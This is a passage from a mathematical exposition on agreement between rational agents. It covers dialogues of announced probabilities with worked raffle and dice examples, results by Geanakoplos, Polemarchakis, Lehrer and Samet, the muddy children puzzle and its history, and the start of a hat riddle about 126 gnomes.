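| Row 1 | 9 win, 3 lose | – | 24 lose | – | – |
| Row 2 | – | 3 win | 9 lose | – | – |
| Row 3 | 24 lose | 8 win | – | – | – |
| Row 4 | – | – | 12 win | – | 36 lose |
| Row 5 | – | 33 lose | 3 lose | 12 win | – |

The ticket comes from row 1 and column 1. Nine of the 36 tickets in Ann's row win, and so do nine of the 36 in Bob's column, so both put the probability of a win at 1/4. They take turns announcing their probabilities, starting with Ann.

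| Announcement | Speaker | What the speaker would say in each remaining row or column | Message | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 1/4 in every row | 1/4 | nothing |
| 2 | Bob | 1/4 in columns 1, 2 and 3; 1 in column 4; 0 in column 5 | 1/4 | columns 4 and 5 |
| 3 | Ann | 1/4 in rows 1, 2 and 3; 1 in row 4; 0 in row 5 | 1/4 | rows 4 and 5 |
| 4 | Bob | 1/4 in column 1; 1 in column 2; 0 in column 3 | 1/4 | columns 2 and 3, and with them all of row 2 |
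| 5 | Ann | 3/4 in row 1; 0 in row 3 | 3/4 | row 3 |
| 6 | Bob | 3/4 in column 1 | 3/4 | nothing |

The example comes from the 2023 article by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, who use fractional weights instead of tickets. Multiplying their weights by 12 gives the numbers above. They give the sum of the weights as 13⅔, but it is 14⅔. The error does not affect the announcements, since each posterior depends only on the ratio of the weights within a row or column.

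### Why they go on learning

Ann and Bob each know from the start that the other will say 1/4, but this is not common knowledge. Ann thinks the column may be 3. If it were, Bob would think the row might be 4. If the row were 4, Ann would think the column might be 5, and if the column were 5, Bob would say 0. Announcements 2, 3 and 4 remove column 5, row 4 and column 3 in turn. Of these, only announcement 4 gives Ann new information about the ticket. It removes 24 losing tickets from her row, leaving 9 winners out of 12.

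In the standoff over the card, the onlooker Cass changed her probability after every announcement. In this conversation, her probability stays at 1/4 until Ann says 3/4. Cass can see progress only by counting the tickets still possible, which fall from 176 to 128, then 80, then 36, while the winning tickets among them fall from 44 to 32, then 20, then 9.

Hidden progress of this kind uses up cells quickly. When Bob repeats Ann's 1/4, Cass's probability is 1/4 before and after, so the tickets Bob rules out must also have an average probability of 1/4. No single column among them can have probability 1/4, or he would have said 1/4 there too. He must therefore rule out at least two columns, one with a probability above 1/4 and one below, whereas in the standoff each announcement needed to rule out only one cell.

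### Almost any transcript is possible

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that any finite sequence of probabilities can be the start of a dialogue between two honest, rational agents with a common prior, provided that whenever one agent says 0 or 1, the other says the same next. They call this condition *certainty acquiescence*. The dialogue can also be chosen so that both agents repeat the last number in the sequence from then on.

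The condition is unavoidable because if Bob announces a probability of 1, he rules out every state in which he would not have been certain of the event. The event then holds in every remaining state, so Ann must also announce 1. But she can announce 99.9999 per cent on one turn and 0.0001 per cent on her next.

The proof constructs the dialogue backwards. For the raffle, it goes as follows:

1. Start with only the 12 tickets in row 1 and column 1. Both agents say 3/4.
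2. To make Bob say 1/4 first, add rows 2 and 3. Row 3 gets 24 losing tickets in column 1, so Bob now has 9 winners out of 36. Row 2 is meant for winning tickets, but column 1 needs no more of them, so row 2 is empty for now.
3. To put a 1/4 from Ann in front of that, add column 2 for winning tickets and column 3 for losing ones, and fill each row until exactly a quarter of its tickets win.
4. Add rows 4 and 5 in the same way for another 1/4 from Bob, and columns 4 and 5 for another from Ann.

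In general, suppose we want Ann to open an existing dialogue by saying b, with b strictly between 0 and 1. If a row has total weight t, of which w is winning, we add winning weight y and losing weight n so that

$$\frac{w+y}{t+y+n} = b.$$

Ann would now say b in every row, so her opening announcement reveals nothing. Bob's column is the same as before, so he gives the same reply as in the smaller example. If this reply is neither 0 nor 1, it rules out both new columns, because he would have been certain in either of them. This leaves the smaller example as it stood just after Bob's opening announcement, and the dialogue continues from there.

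Each added announcement gives the listener two more cells, so the raffle grows from one row and one column to 3 × 1, 3 × 3, 5 × 3 and finally 5 × 5. A sequence of T announcements takes 2T cells, counting both rows and columns, so a sequence of 100 takes 200.

Long dialogues require large partitions, whatever the construction. If someone changes their mind at the hundredth announcement, the second to the ninety-ninth must all have been informative. By the bound for two agents, that requires at least 100 cells. If the first 99 announcements were all the same number, at least 199 cells are necessary, because each informative repetition removes two cells.

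### An expert who never moves

One agent may know so much that nothing the other could say would change her mind. In a second raffle, with 3,280 tickets, Ann is an expert in this sense if the ticket comes from row 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 27 win, 9 lose | – | – | – | – |
| Row 2 | – | 27 win | 9 lose | – | – |
| Row 3 | 72 lose | 216 win | – | – | – |
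| Row 4 | – | – | 3 win | – | 1 lose |
| Row 5 | – | 729 lose | – | 2,187 win | – |

This raffle is Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's second example, with their weights multiplied by 36. The ticket again comes from row 1 and column 1. All the tickets in row 1 are in column 1, so Ann already knows Bob's column. The announcements are 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4, and the rows and columns drop out in the same order as in the first raffle.

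Bob does not adopt Ann's 3/4 immediately because he doesn't know that she is an expert. She would also say 3/4 in row 3, where she could not tell column 1 from column 2. Every ticket in both row 3 and column 1 loses, so if Bob knew that she was in row 3, he would put the probability at 0. He moves to 3/4 only when she says it for the third time, because in row 3 she would have said 0 by then.

In this raffle, Bob's opinion stays at 1/4 until he adopts the expert's. By the theorem, though, his opinion can take any path between 0 and 1 while hers stays fixed. In a smaller raffle built the same way, his opinion moves away from hers before he agrees with her.

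| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 win, 1 lose | – | – | – |
| Row 2 | 26 lose | 78 win | – | – |
| Row 3 | 24 win | – | – | 8 lose |
| Row 4 | – | 78 lose | 234 win | – |

Ann says 3/4 each time, and Bob says 1/2, then 1/10, then 3/4. His 1/2 rules out columns 3 and 4. If the row were 3, Ann would now be certain of a win, so she rules out that row when she repeats 3/4. This removes 24 winning tickets from Bob's column, and he lowers his probability to 1/10 even though the expert has just repeated a high one. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis compare such dialogues to Plato's, where Protagoras at first seems to move further from the answer Socrates is leading him to.

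They also suggest treating an agent's silence as a repetition of that agent's last opinion. A recording of one person who keeps changing her mind could then be one side of a conversation with a silent expert.

### Earlier and infinite versions

Polemarchakis (2016), in *Rational Dialogs*, had already argued that eventual consensus is the only property of a rational dialogue. He considered sequences of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 whose last two members are equal. In his model every combination of a row and a column is equally likely, and only the probability of the event varies between combinations. This makes the partitions larger: his example for 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4 has four rows and four columns, while the later construction needs three of each. The general step of his proof, as printed, also fails for high probabilities, because each column he adds can raise the average of only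 one row. The 2023 proof avoids this by letting the weights vary.

*Monologues, dialogues, and common priors* (Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet, 2022) examines which infinite transcripts are possible when both agents speak at the same time and there can be countably many states. The goal is to determine from the transcript alone whether the two agents lack a common prior. Any finite part of a dialogue is consistent with a common prior, so the test requires the whole infinite transcript.

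The test uses a limit on how much one person can change her mind while learning. If an announcement raises Cass's probability of a win from p to p′, it cannot have added any winning tickets, so the probability of the public event must have fallen to at most p/p′ of its former value. If her probability of a win falls instead, the same argument applied to the losing tickets gives a bound of (1 − p)/(1 − p′).

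In a standoff between 1/3 and 1/2, Cass adopts each speaker's number in turn. Each rise leaves at most 2/3 of the remaining probability and each fall at most 3/4, so a rise and a fall together at least halve it. This is why the long standoffs over the card were improbable, and the same is true of any long standoff between these two numbers, whatever the partitions. The argument does not limit the probability of a long run of equal numbers, because Cass's number does not change during one.

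If Cass's movements add up to infinity while her probability stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, these fractions multiply to zero, so the infinite transcript had prior probability zero. Di Tillio and colleagues turn this into an exact criterion for two sequences that stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1 and each move by a finite total amount. Two such sequences can form a dialogue with a common prior and positive probability if and only if the gaps between the agents' simultaneous announcements have a finite sum.

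In one of their examples, one agent's probability never rises, the other's never falls, and both approach 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307. From the second round on, the gaps between the two agents' probabilities are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The sum of these gaps is infinite, so the agents cannot have had a common prior, even though their probabilities converge. But if the true state may have prior probability zero, a common prior can produce any two infinite sequences of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, including ones that never converge.

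### What an observer can tell from the words

An observer who knows only that Ann and Bob have each said 1/4 twice cannot tell whether they are making progress. If a quarter of the tickets in their raffle win and neither has private information about it, they will say 1/4 forever. But if they are in the 176-ticket raffle, three of these four announcements were informative and the next one will be 3/4.

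If no one has said 0 or 1, even a long transcript sets no upper limit on the number of rounds still to come. We can extend it by as many announcements as we like, and the theorem provides partitions that fit the longer version.

Even rough knowledge of the partitions changes this. Suppose the observer knows that each agent has at most ten cells. Each time an agent makes an informative repetition of the other's number, it must rule out at least two cells. It can never rule out the true cell, so it can make at most four such repetitions. After ten equal numbers in a row, the dialogue must be over.

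The theorem also does not establish how common such transcripts are. Like the standoffs, the raffles depend on exact equalities that almost no prior satisfies. An observer who considers such coincidences unlikely has some reason to think that a long run of equal probabilities is a standstill.

This reasoning is much weaker when people announce something coarser than a probability. *Market Crashes Without External Shocks* (Hart and Tauman, 1997) describes two traders who watch each other's orders. Each sells if they think the probability of bad news is at least 0.3, and buys otherwise. There are nine equally likely states, and the news is bad in states 1, 5 and 9.

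- First trader's partition: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}
- Second trader's partition: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}

In state 1, the first trader starts with a probability of 1/3 and sells, while the second starts with 1/4 and buys. They place the same orders on each of the first four days. These orders rule out state 9 on the first day, 7 and 8 on the second, 5 and 6 on the third, and 4 on the fourth. On the fifth day both traders have a probability of 1/3 and both sell, although no news has arrived from outside. With (n + 1)² states instead of nine, the orders stay the same for 2n days.

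Small changes to the prior make no difference, even if they give the two traders different priors, because all that matters is whether each probability is above or below 0.3. The example needs other traders in the market, because if these two could trade only with each other, the buyer would take into account that his order goes through only when the other sells. Hart and Tauman had in mind the crash of October 1987, when Wall Street lost over 20 per cent in a day without any significant bad news. Their model shows that such a crash can happen without outside news, but it isn't evidence that this one did.

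An outsider who intervenes without knowing the partitions can also stall a dialogue. In an example from Polemarchakis, Ann again knows the row and Bob the column, and six combinations are equally likely: row 1 with column 1 or 2, row 2 with column 1, 2 or 3, and row 3 with column 2. The event holds in row 1 with column 1, which is the true state, and in row 2 with column 2. Ann says 1/2, which she would say only in row 1, so Bob knows that the event holds and says 1.

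Now suppose an official first announces that the column is not 3, which both already know. Ann would then say 1/2 in row 2 as well as in row 1, so Bob can no longer tell from her announcement which of these rows she is in. He also says 1/2, whether the column is 1 or 2, and neither ever learns that the event holds.

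## Two dice: agreement at once, with information left unshared

Ann and Bob each roll a fair die where the other cannot see it, and they want to know whether the two rolls match. There are 36 states, one for each pair of rolls. Ann has six cells, one for each number she might roll, and so does Bob. Whatever Ann rolls, Bob's die has one chance in six of showing the same number, so she puts the probability of a match at 1/6. Bob says 1/6 for the same reason.

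Each of them would say 1/6 in every state, so their posteriors are common knowledge before anyone speaks, and they learn nothing by repeating 1/6. But if Ann named her roll, Bob would know whether the rolls match, and his reply would tell her. Pooling their information would always move their shared probability from 1/6 to 0 or 1.

Dawid and Mortera (2017), in *A Note on Prediction Markets*, trace a version with two coins to the 1982 article by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis. They call a consensus *complete* if it equals the probability that pooling would give, *vacuous* if it never differs from the prior, and *limited* if it lies in between. A consensus is vacuous exactly when neither agent's private information, taken alone, has any bearing on the event. If neither agent's information does, as with the dice, no announcement is informative. Conversely, at the end of any dialogue Ann's private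 information adds nothing to what is public, so if the public information adds nothing to the prior, Ann's information alone had no bearing on the event.

### Slightly unfair dice

Now suppose that both dice are slightly unfair and land on the numbers 1 to 6 with probabilities of 16.4, 16.5, 16.6, 16.7, 16.8 and 17.0 per cent. Ann's probability of a match is the chance that Bob's die shows her number, so she says 16.4 per cent if she rolled a 1 and 17.0 per cent if she rolled a 6. All six percentages are different, so her first announcement reveals her roll, and Bob replies with 0 or 100 per cent. The change to the dice barely affects the probability of a match before anyone rolls, which is 16.669 per cent instead of 16.667, but Ann and Bob now both learn whether their dice match, whereas with fair dice their announcements revealed nothing.

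If only Ann's die is unfair, she still says 1/6 whatever she rolls, because Bob's die is equally likely to show any number. Bob's reply then reveals his roll, so Ann can give the answer on her second turn.

The dice can also produce a limited consensus. Suppose each die has a 16.45 per cent chance of landing on 1 and the same chance of landing on 2, with the other numbers as before. If Ann says 16.45 per cent, Bob knows that she rolled a 1 or a 2. If he also rolled a 1 or a 2, he says 1/2, and they both stay at 1/2 from then on.

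### Why one exchange is almost always enough

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, with probability 1, two agents who exchange posteriors once reach the posterior they would have reached by pooling their information. The probability is over the choice of prior. We fix the states, the event and the agents' two finite partitions, then pick the prior probabilities of the states at random from a continuous range.

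One announcement can fail to identify Ann's cell only if she would say the same number in two cells, C and D. For an event A, this means

$$\frac{P(A \cap C)}{P(C)} = \frac{P(A \cap D)}{P(D)}.$$

Suppose C contains states both inside and outside the event. If we vary the weight of one state in C with the others fixed, the left side either strictly increases or strictly decreases, so at most one weight produces a tie. A randomly chosen weight has probability zero of being that value. Since there are only finitely many pairs of cells, the probability of any such tie is also zero. The only remaining ties are between cells that both lie entirely inside the event or both lie entirely outside it. These ties don't matter, because Ann then says 1 or 0, which settles whether the event occurred.

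Bob therefore learns all he needs from Ann's first number and replies with the pooled probability. Ann adopts it, even if Bob would have given the same reply in several of his cells. For almost every prior, the dialogue has length at most two, however many cells the agents have.

The six-state standoff over the card, which took four informative announcements, breaks down in this way if state 3 has weight 1.1 instead of 1 and the true state is still 5. The change is like adding a single 3 to a bag of 80 cards, but it makes Bob's announcement in {2, 3} different from his announcement in {4, 5, 6}.

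| Announcement | Speaker | What the speaker would say in each remaining cell | Message | Public event afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | 1 in {1}; 0.355 in {2, 3}; 1/3 in {4, 5, 6} | 1/3 | {4, 5, 6} |
| 2 | Ann | 0 in {4}; 1/2 in {5, 6} | 1/2 | {5, 6} |
| 3 | Bob | 1/2 in {5, 6} | 1/2 | {5, 6} |

If Ann starts, the length falls from five to two. With either set of weights, the final probability is 1/2, the same as pooling would have given. Ties between cells only delayed the pooled result in the standoff, but with fair dice they prevent it.

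### Two coin flips

Abigail and Benjamin each saw heads on one randomly chosen flip of the biased coin. Both initially gave a 90 per cent probability that the coin was biased towards heads, and they then agreed on about 94 per cent.

If they had also told each other which flip they saw, they would have ended at a different number. For the same flip, the probability stays at 90 per cent. For different flips, it is

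$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.988.$$

Their 94 per cent is an average of these two probabilities, weighted by a 55 per cent chance that they saw the same flip, so they could not have reached it by pooling their information.

The tie here is that Abigail would say 90 per cent after seeing heads on either flip. Suppose instead that she had a 60 per cent chance of seeing the first flip. She would still first announce 90 per cent, but Benjamin would reply with 93.1 per cent if he saw the first flip and 94.8 per cent if he saw the second. Abigail would then know both flips and announce the pooled result, 90 or 98.8 per cent.

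### Information that adds up and information that combines

Abigail and Benjamin would also have reached the pooled result if they had been certain to see different flips, because their observations would then have been independent given the coin's bias. In *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) define *false consensus* as agents settling on a probability that differs from the pooled one, and prove that it never occurs under this condition.

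For a yes-or-no question, the reason is visible in the odds. Let x be Ann's cell and y be Bob's. If x and y are independent given A and also given its negation, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid x, y)}{P(\text{not } A \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \cdot \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid \text{not } A)} \cdot \frac{P(y \mid A)}{P(y \mid \text{not } A)}.$$

Bob can work out the factor for Ann's cell from her posterior, and he needs nothing else from her. She may announce the same posterior in many cells, but they all have the same factor, so Bob doesn't need to know which one she is in. With two different flips, the odds are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, which is the 98.8 per cent above.

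The dice are at the opposite extreme. The rolls are independent, but once we know they match, either roll determines the other. Each roll alone carries no information about whether they match, while the two together carry 0.65 bits. Kong and Schoenebeck's proof shows that this cannot happen under their condition, because the two agents' information together is then worth at most the sum of what each agent's is worth alone. Once neither agent has anything to add, they therefore have nothing left to pool.

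Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, measure the value of information by how much it reduces the expected squared error of a forecast. They require that Ann's information is never worth more to someone who has Bob's than to someone who lacks it, no matter how far the agents have narrowed down each other's cells. Under this condition, agents who nearly agree are also close to the pooled answer. The dice example violates the condition, because Ann's roll reduces the error by 5/36 for someone who knows Bob's roll and by nothing for someone who does not.

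### Which partitions allow immediate agreement

In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet (2011) take the partitions and an event as given and ask whether any common prior could make it common knowledge that both agents assign the event the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1. With finite partitions, such a prior exists if and only if there is a state in which it is common knowledge that neither agent knows whether the event is true.

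The condition is necessary, because an agent who knew the answer would say 0 or 1. With the dice, neither player can tell from their own roll whether there is a match, so the condition holds. It fails for the event that Bob's roll is higher than Ann's. If Ann rolls a 6, she knows that Bob's roll is not higher, and every cell of the meet includes a state where she rolls a 6.

To show that the condition is also sufficient, Lehrer and Samet use a *loop*, a closed walk that alternates between states inside the event and states outside it. Ann cannot distinguish the two states of one step, Bob cannot distinguish those of the next, and so on. With the dice, one loop is

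(1, 1) → (1, 2) → (2, 2) → (2, 1) → (1, 1),

where Ann's roll comes first. If every state in a loop has the same weight and all other states have weight zero, each cell that touches the loop is half inside the event, so both agents say 1/2. A loop must exist whenever the condition holds in a finite model. Neither agent ever knows the answer, so from any state the walk can always continue to the opposite kind of state, and it eventually returns to a state it has already visited.

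A dialogue that ends at a probability strictly between 0 and 1 must therefore end with a loop in the public event. In the card example, states 5 and 6 form a loop of two because neither agent can tell them apart. If pooling the agents' information would settle the question, no loop can have only two states, so at least four states must remain. Exactly four remained for Ann and Bob after the official's announcement stalled their dialogue.

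A prior that produces immediate agreement can exist without being likely. In one of Lehrer and Samet's examples, two firms each know only whether they themselves are profitable, and the event is that both are profitable or neither is. If the prior gives probability p to each of the two matching states and q to each of the other two, both firms say p/(p + q). These are the only priors with positive weight on all four states that produce immediate agreement, and they form a line within a three-dimensional space of priors.

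With infinitely many states, permanent ignorance is not enough. Suppose each firm's profit can be any whole number, positive or negative, and the event is that the second firm's profit is higher. Neither firm can ever know this from its own profit, but no common prior makes them agree from the start on a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Lehrer and Samet's general condition requires a non-empty finite set of states in which it is common knowledge that neither agent knows the answer, even after both learn that the true state is in the set. Here any finite set has a largest profit m for the first firm. If that firm still does not know the answer at m, the set must contain a state in which the second firm earns more than m. In that state the second firm would know that its profit is higher, because the first firm earns at most m, so the set fails the condition.

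### Are long dialogues mere coincidences?

The 1982 result suggests that long dialogues and vacuous agreements are special cases that disappear with the slightest change in the prior. This describes the raffles fairly well. But the result applies to finite partitions, exact probabilities and priors without any special structure, and many situations don't meet all three conditions.

Ties can come from symmetry. Manufacturers try to make dice fair, so a model that treats all priors as equally plausible is a poor guide to dice. Symmetry can also make long dialogues the rule. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, study a task that, in a small version, has three independent bits b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Ann sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. Given all three, the probability of the event is

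$$0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1 b_2 + 0.10\,b_1 b_2 b_3.$$

Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. Ann says 0.70, which reveals b₁ but not b₃, because the terms that contain Bob's bit average to zero for her. Bob combines this with his own bit and says 0.55. Ann can now infer b₂ and says 0.45, the pooled probability. With K bits and suitable weights, the dialogue has K informative announcements whatever the bits are, whereas the long standoffs over the card occurred only in improbable states. But a small known bias in b₂ would let Ann's first announcement reveal b₃ too. If b₂ were +1 with probability 0.51, she would open with 0.705 or 0.701, depending on b₃.

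Some changes to a prior leave the symmetry intact. In an example from Dawid and Mortera, Ann sees a random input and Bob sees an output, which is the input times an unknown slope, plus noise. They exchange their full probability distributions for the slope. The input and the noise are each as likely to be positive as negative, so the pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) are equally good evidence for any given slope. Ann and Bob end up knowing the size of each other's number, but not whether the signs match. Making positive slopes more likely in the prior doesn't help them find out, because neither agent's own sign is evidence of whether the two signs match.

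Some ties do not depend on symmetry. Dawid and Mortera also consider two experts who forecast the price of a 1993 car, one from 11 measurements and the other from 9 different ones, under a normal model based on data for 82 cars. Many sets of measurements lead to the same forecast, so a single forecast cannot reveal all of an expert's measurements. For one car, the experts would separately have forecast about $40,600 and $30,600. When they take turns, they reach the pooled forecast of about $39,700 in the tenth round, after the second expert has announced nine numbers and so revealed all nine measurements. The 1982 result assumes finite partitions, so it does not cover this case.

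Rounding also creates ties. If Ann and Bob round to whole percentages, she says 17 after every roll of the unfair die except a 1. More generally, there are only 101 whole percentages, so an agent with 1,000 cells must give the same answer in at least ten of them.

Messages such as "I don't know", or the buy and sell orders of Hart and Tauman's traders, are coarser still, and different information can produce the same message even after small changes in the prior. In the three-bit example, suppose Ann and Bob say only whether they think the event is more likely than not. Ann says yes at 0.70. Bob says yes at 0.55, but he would also have said yes if b₂ had been +1, so Ann learns nothing and repeats her yes. Both keep saying yes, although the pooled probability is 0.45. Shi and colleagues show that the agents settle on the wrong answer in this way a quarter of the time. The 51 per cent bias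 that would have revealed b₃ in an exact probability makes no difference, because Ann says yes at both 0.705 and 0.701.

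## Muddy children: silence as an announcement

A group of children have been playing outside, and some now have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except his or her own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then repeatedly asks them whether they know if they themselves are muddy, and each time they all answer simultaneously. It is common knowledge that the children are honest and reason perfectly.

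If m children are muddy, everyone says "I don't know" for the first m − 1 rounds, and in round m the muddy children say that they know. "I don't know" reveals about as little as the yes and no answers that left Ann and Bob agreeing on a wrong answer, but here the children always find out exactly who is muddy. The father's statement is puzzling because when two or more children are muddy, all of the children can already see that it is true, yet without it they would keep saying "I don't know" forever.

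### The puzzle as partitions

A state specifies who is muddy, so there are 2ⁿ states for n children. With three children, Ann, Bob and Dora, we write each state as three digits in that order, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. In state 110, Ann and Bob are muddy and Dora is clean. Each of a child's cells is a pair of states that differ only in whether that child is muddy.

- Ann's partition: {000, 100}, {010, 110}, {001, 101}, {011, 111}
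- Bob's partition: {000, 010}, {100, 110}, {001, 011}, {101, 111}
- Dora's partition: {000, 001}, {100, 101}, {010, 011}, {110, 111}

The eight states can be drawn as the corners of a cube. Each edge joins two states that one child cannot tell apart. Ann's four edges run in one direction, Bob's in another and Dora's in the third.

Before the father speaks, each of a child's cells contains one state in which that child is muddy and one in which the child is clean. All three children would therefore say "I don't know" in every state, so their answers would never rule out any state. In the version Aaronson (2015) tells in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, a teacher first questions a hundred muddy children repeatedly, without making any statement and without result.

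The father's statement removes 000 and the three edges that meet there, one for each child. Each child now has one cell with a single state: {100} for Ann, {010} for Bob and {001} for Dora. If all three are muddy, the dialogue continues as follows.

| Announcement | States removed | Public event afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Father: at least one is muddy | 000 | the other seven states |
| Round 1: nobody knows | 100, 010, 001 | 110, 101, 011, 111 |
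| Round 2: nobody knows | 110, 101, 011 | 111 |
| Round 3: all three know | none | 111 |

The first silent round removes the three corners next to 000, where a single muddy child would have seen two clean faces. This leaves some cells with only one state, such as Ann's {110}. The second silent round removes the next three corners, so only 111 remains.

### Why it takes m rounds

For any number of children, the public event after r silent rounds consists of all states with at least r + 1 muddy faces. The proof is by induction on r, and the base case, r = 0, is the father's statement.

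Suppose that the states remaining before some round are those with at least k muddy faces. A child knows whether his or her own face is muddy only if one of the two states in the child's cell has been removed. Those two states differ by one muddy face, so the removed one has k − 1 muddy faces and the remaining one has k, which means the child is muddy. Conversely, if exactly k children are muddy, each of them knows that he or she is muddy, because the state in which that child is clean has been removed. When everyone says "I don't know", this removes the states with exactly k muddy faces and no others, so the remaining states have at least k + 1.

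With m muddy children, the first m − 1 rounds are therefore silent, and the muddy children say in round m that they know they are muddy. Their answers show everyone who is muddy, so the clean children say in round m + 1 that they know they are clean. Van Ditmarsch (2026) notes in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* that many accounts leave out this extra round. If the father asks only those who know they are muddy to speak, the clean children never do.

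### What the father adds

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain the effect of the father's statement by counting levels of knowledge. If m children are muddy, then before the father speaks, "everyone knows that everyone knows … that someone is muddy" is true when "everyone knows" appears up to m − 1 times, and false when it appears m times.

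Liang's ant shows why, because each of its jumps changes one face, so it needs m jumps to get from the true state to the state where everyone is clean. If the true state is 111, Ann thinks it may be 011. In 011, Bob would think it might be 001, and in 001, Dora would think it might be 000. The father's public statement supplies the missing level of knowledge and all the levels above it, which he could not have done by telling each child privately.

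As in the standoff over the card, the listeners can predict most of the announcements. In Aaronson's group, each child sees 99 muddy faces, so she knows that the first 98 rounds will be silent. She learns that her own forehead is muddy only when round 99 is also silent.

### Ten children and 5,110 cells

Ten children have 1,024 states, and each child has 512 cells. The general bound on informative announcements, which is the total number of cells minus one for each agent, is therefore

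$$10 \times (512 - 1) = 5{,}110.$$

With ten children, 1,023 states remain after the father's statement, so at most 1,022 further announcements can be informative. But every child says "I know" within ten rounds, and at most nine of those rounds are informative.

If all ten children are muddy, the nine silent rounds remove 10, 45, 120, 210, 252, 210, 120, 45 and 10 states, or 1,022 in total. They also remove all 5,110 cells that the bound counts. The bound allows for cells disappearing one at a time, but the fifth silent round alone removes 126 cells from each child's partition, or 1,260 in total.

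Many cells disappear together because the puzzle treats all the children alike. Gierasimczuk and Szymanik (2011), in *A Note on a Generalization of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, use this to simplify the model, tracking only how many children are muddy and how many muddy faces a child sees. For ten children there are 11 possible totals and 10 possible observations, so their model has 21 states instead of 1,024. The totals form a line from 0 to 10. The father's statement removes 0, and each silent round removes the next number, so the children take longer when the true total is further from 0.

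### Other opening statements

If the father says that at least four children are muddy, the children need three fewer rounds than if he says that at least one is. If he says that an even number are muddy, they all know immediately, because only one of the two states in each cell has an even total. "At most five of you are muddy" removes the states with six or more muddy children, so among ten children, the clean ones are the first to know. In a group of five or fewer, it removes no states, and the children never find out. Gierasimczuk and Szymanik contrast this announcement with "most of you are muddy", which works for a group of any size.

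The father can also start the process with a statement about particular children. In *Muddy Waters*, van Ditmarsch (2025) points out that three children will all find out whether they are muddy, whichever one of the eight states their father removes. If he says, "It is not the case that Ann and Bob are muddy and Dora is clean," he removes 110, and the number of rounds depends on how many faces in the true state differ from 110. If only Dora is muddy, all three faces differ, and the children know in round three.

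A more informative statement can leave the children worse off. "Bob or Dora is muddy" removes 100 as well as 000. If all three are muddy, Bob and Dora learn in round two that they are muddy, but Ann never learns that she is. This is because the statement removes one of her cells completely and leaves her other three intact, and Bob and Dora give the same answers whether she is muddy or clean.

### One at a time or all together

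The oldest trace of the puzzle in van Ditmarsch's history is a footnote in an 1823 edition of Rabelais. It describes a game in which people pinch their neighbours' faces, and two players secretly blacken their fingers with burnt cork. Each victim thinks that everyone is laughing at someone else. In Japan the puzzle is known as Dirac's riddle, after the physicist Paul Dirac, who visited in 1929. Maurice Kraitchik published a version in 1942 with three philosophers who wake up with painted faces. J. E. Littlewood's 1953 version has three ladies in a railway carriage, and he extended it to larger groups by induction. Barwise in 1981 and Halpern and Moses in 1984 made the puzzle a standard example in the logic of knowledge.

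Kraitchik and Littlewood describe how one person realises that his or her own face is dirty. As van Ditmarsch remarks, the other two are equally good at logic and should realise it too. Neither author specifies the order in which they act, though it can determine who finds out.

Suppose that Ann, Bob and Dora are all muddy and answer one at a time after their father's statement.

| Speaker | States in which the speaker would know | Answer | Public event afterwards |
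|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | I don't know | 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| Bob | 010, 110 | I don't know | 001, 101, 011, 111 |
| Dora | 001, 101, 011, 111 | I am muddy | 001, 101, 011, 111 |

After two answers, Dora knows whether she is muddy, but Ann and Bob never learn whether they are. Graham (2005) works through the same case in *Hats*, with three girls in red hats. He first says that every girl will eventually be able to name her colour, but his analysis shows that only the third can.

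To learn whether her own face is muddy, Ann needs an announcement that removes one state of a pair and leaves the other. When all three children answer together, the first round removes 010 and leaves 110, so her cell shrinks from {010, 110} to {110}. When they take turns, Bob has already heard Ann's answer, so he would know that he was muddy in 110 as well as in 010. An "I don't know" from him would therefore remove both states, which are Ann's whole cell. Once Ann has spoken alone, the public event is that Bob or Dora is muddy. She stayed permanently uncertain when her father announced the same thing, and she would not find out here even if everyone answered together from then on.

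The same happens in larger groups. If the first few children all say "I don't know", it becomes common knowledge that at least one of the children who have not yet spoken is muddy. The first child to know is therefore the last muddy one in the speaking order. Any children after that one learn that they are clean, and those who spoke earlier never find out whether they are muddy. With ten muddy children, the tenth knows after nine single answers, compared with nine full rounds if they answer together. But the other nine are still uncertain, and 512 states remain possible.

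It can also matter whether the children see who knows whether they are muddy or hear only that somebody does. In the original puzzle they find out who is muddy either way. But suppose their father says that nobody is muddy, or only Ann is, or only Ann and Bob are. Dora then knows that she is clean in all three cases, so a report that somebody knows rules out none of them. If the children who know step forward instead, Bob and Dora do so when nobody is muddy, Dora alone when only Ann is, and Ann and Dora when Ann and Bob are. As van Ditmarsch (2025) shows, one round is then enough for everyone to learn who is muddy.

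### The riddle of the 126 gnomes

In a riddle that the mathematician Gerhard Woeginger wrote for a 2013 Advent calendar, Santa puts coloured hats on 126 gnomes. Each gnome can see every hat except his own, and nobody has told them which colours there are. Santa says that he has chosen the colours so that each gnome can work out his own. He then rings a bell every five minutes, and any gnome who has worked out his colour must leave at the next ring. The rings at which nobody leaves matter as much as those at which some gnomes do.

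| Ring | Who leaves |
|---|---|
| 1 | ten gnomes |
| 2 | all gnomes in four shades of yellow |
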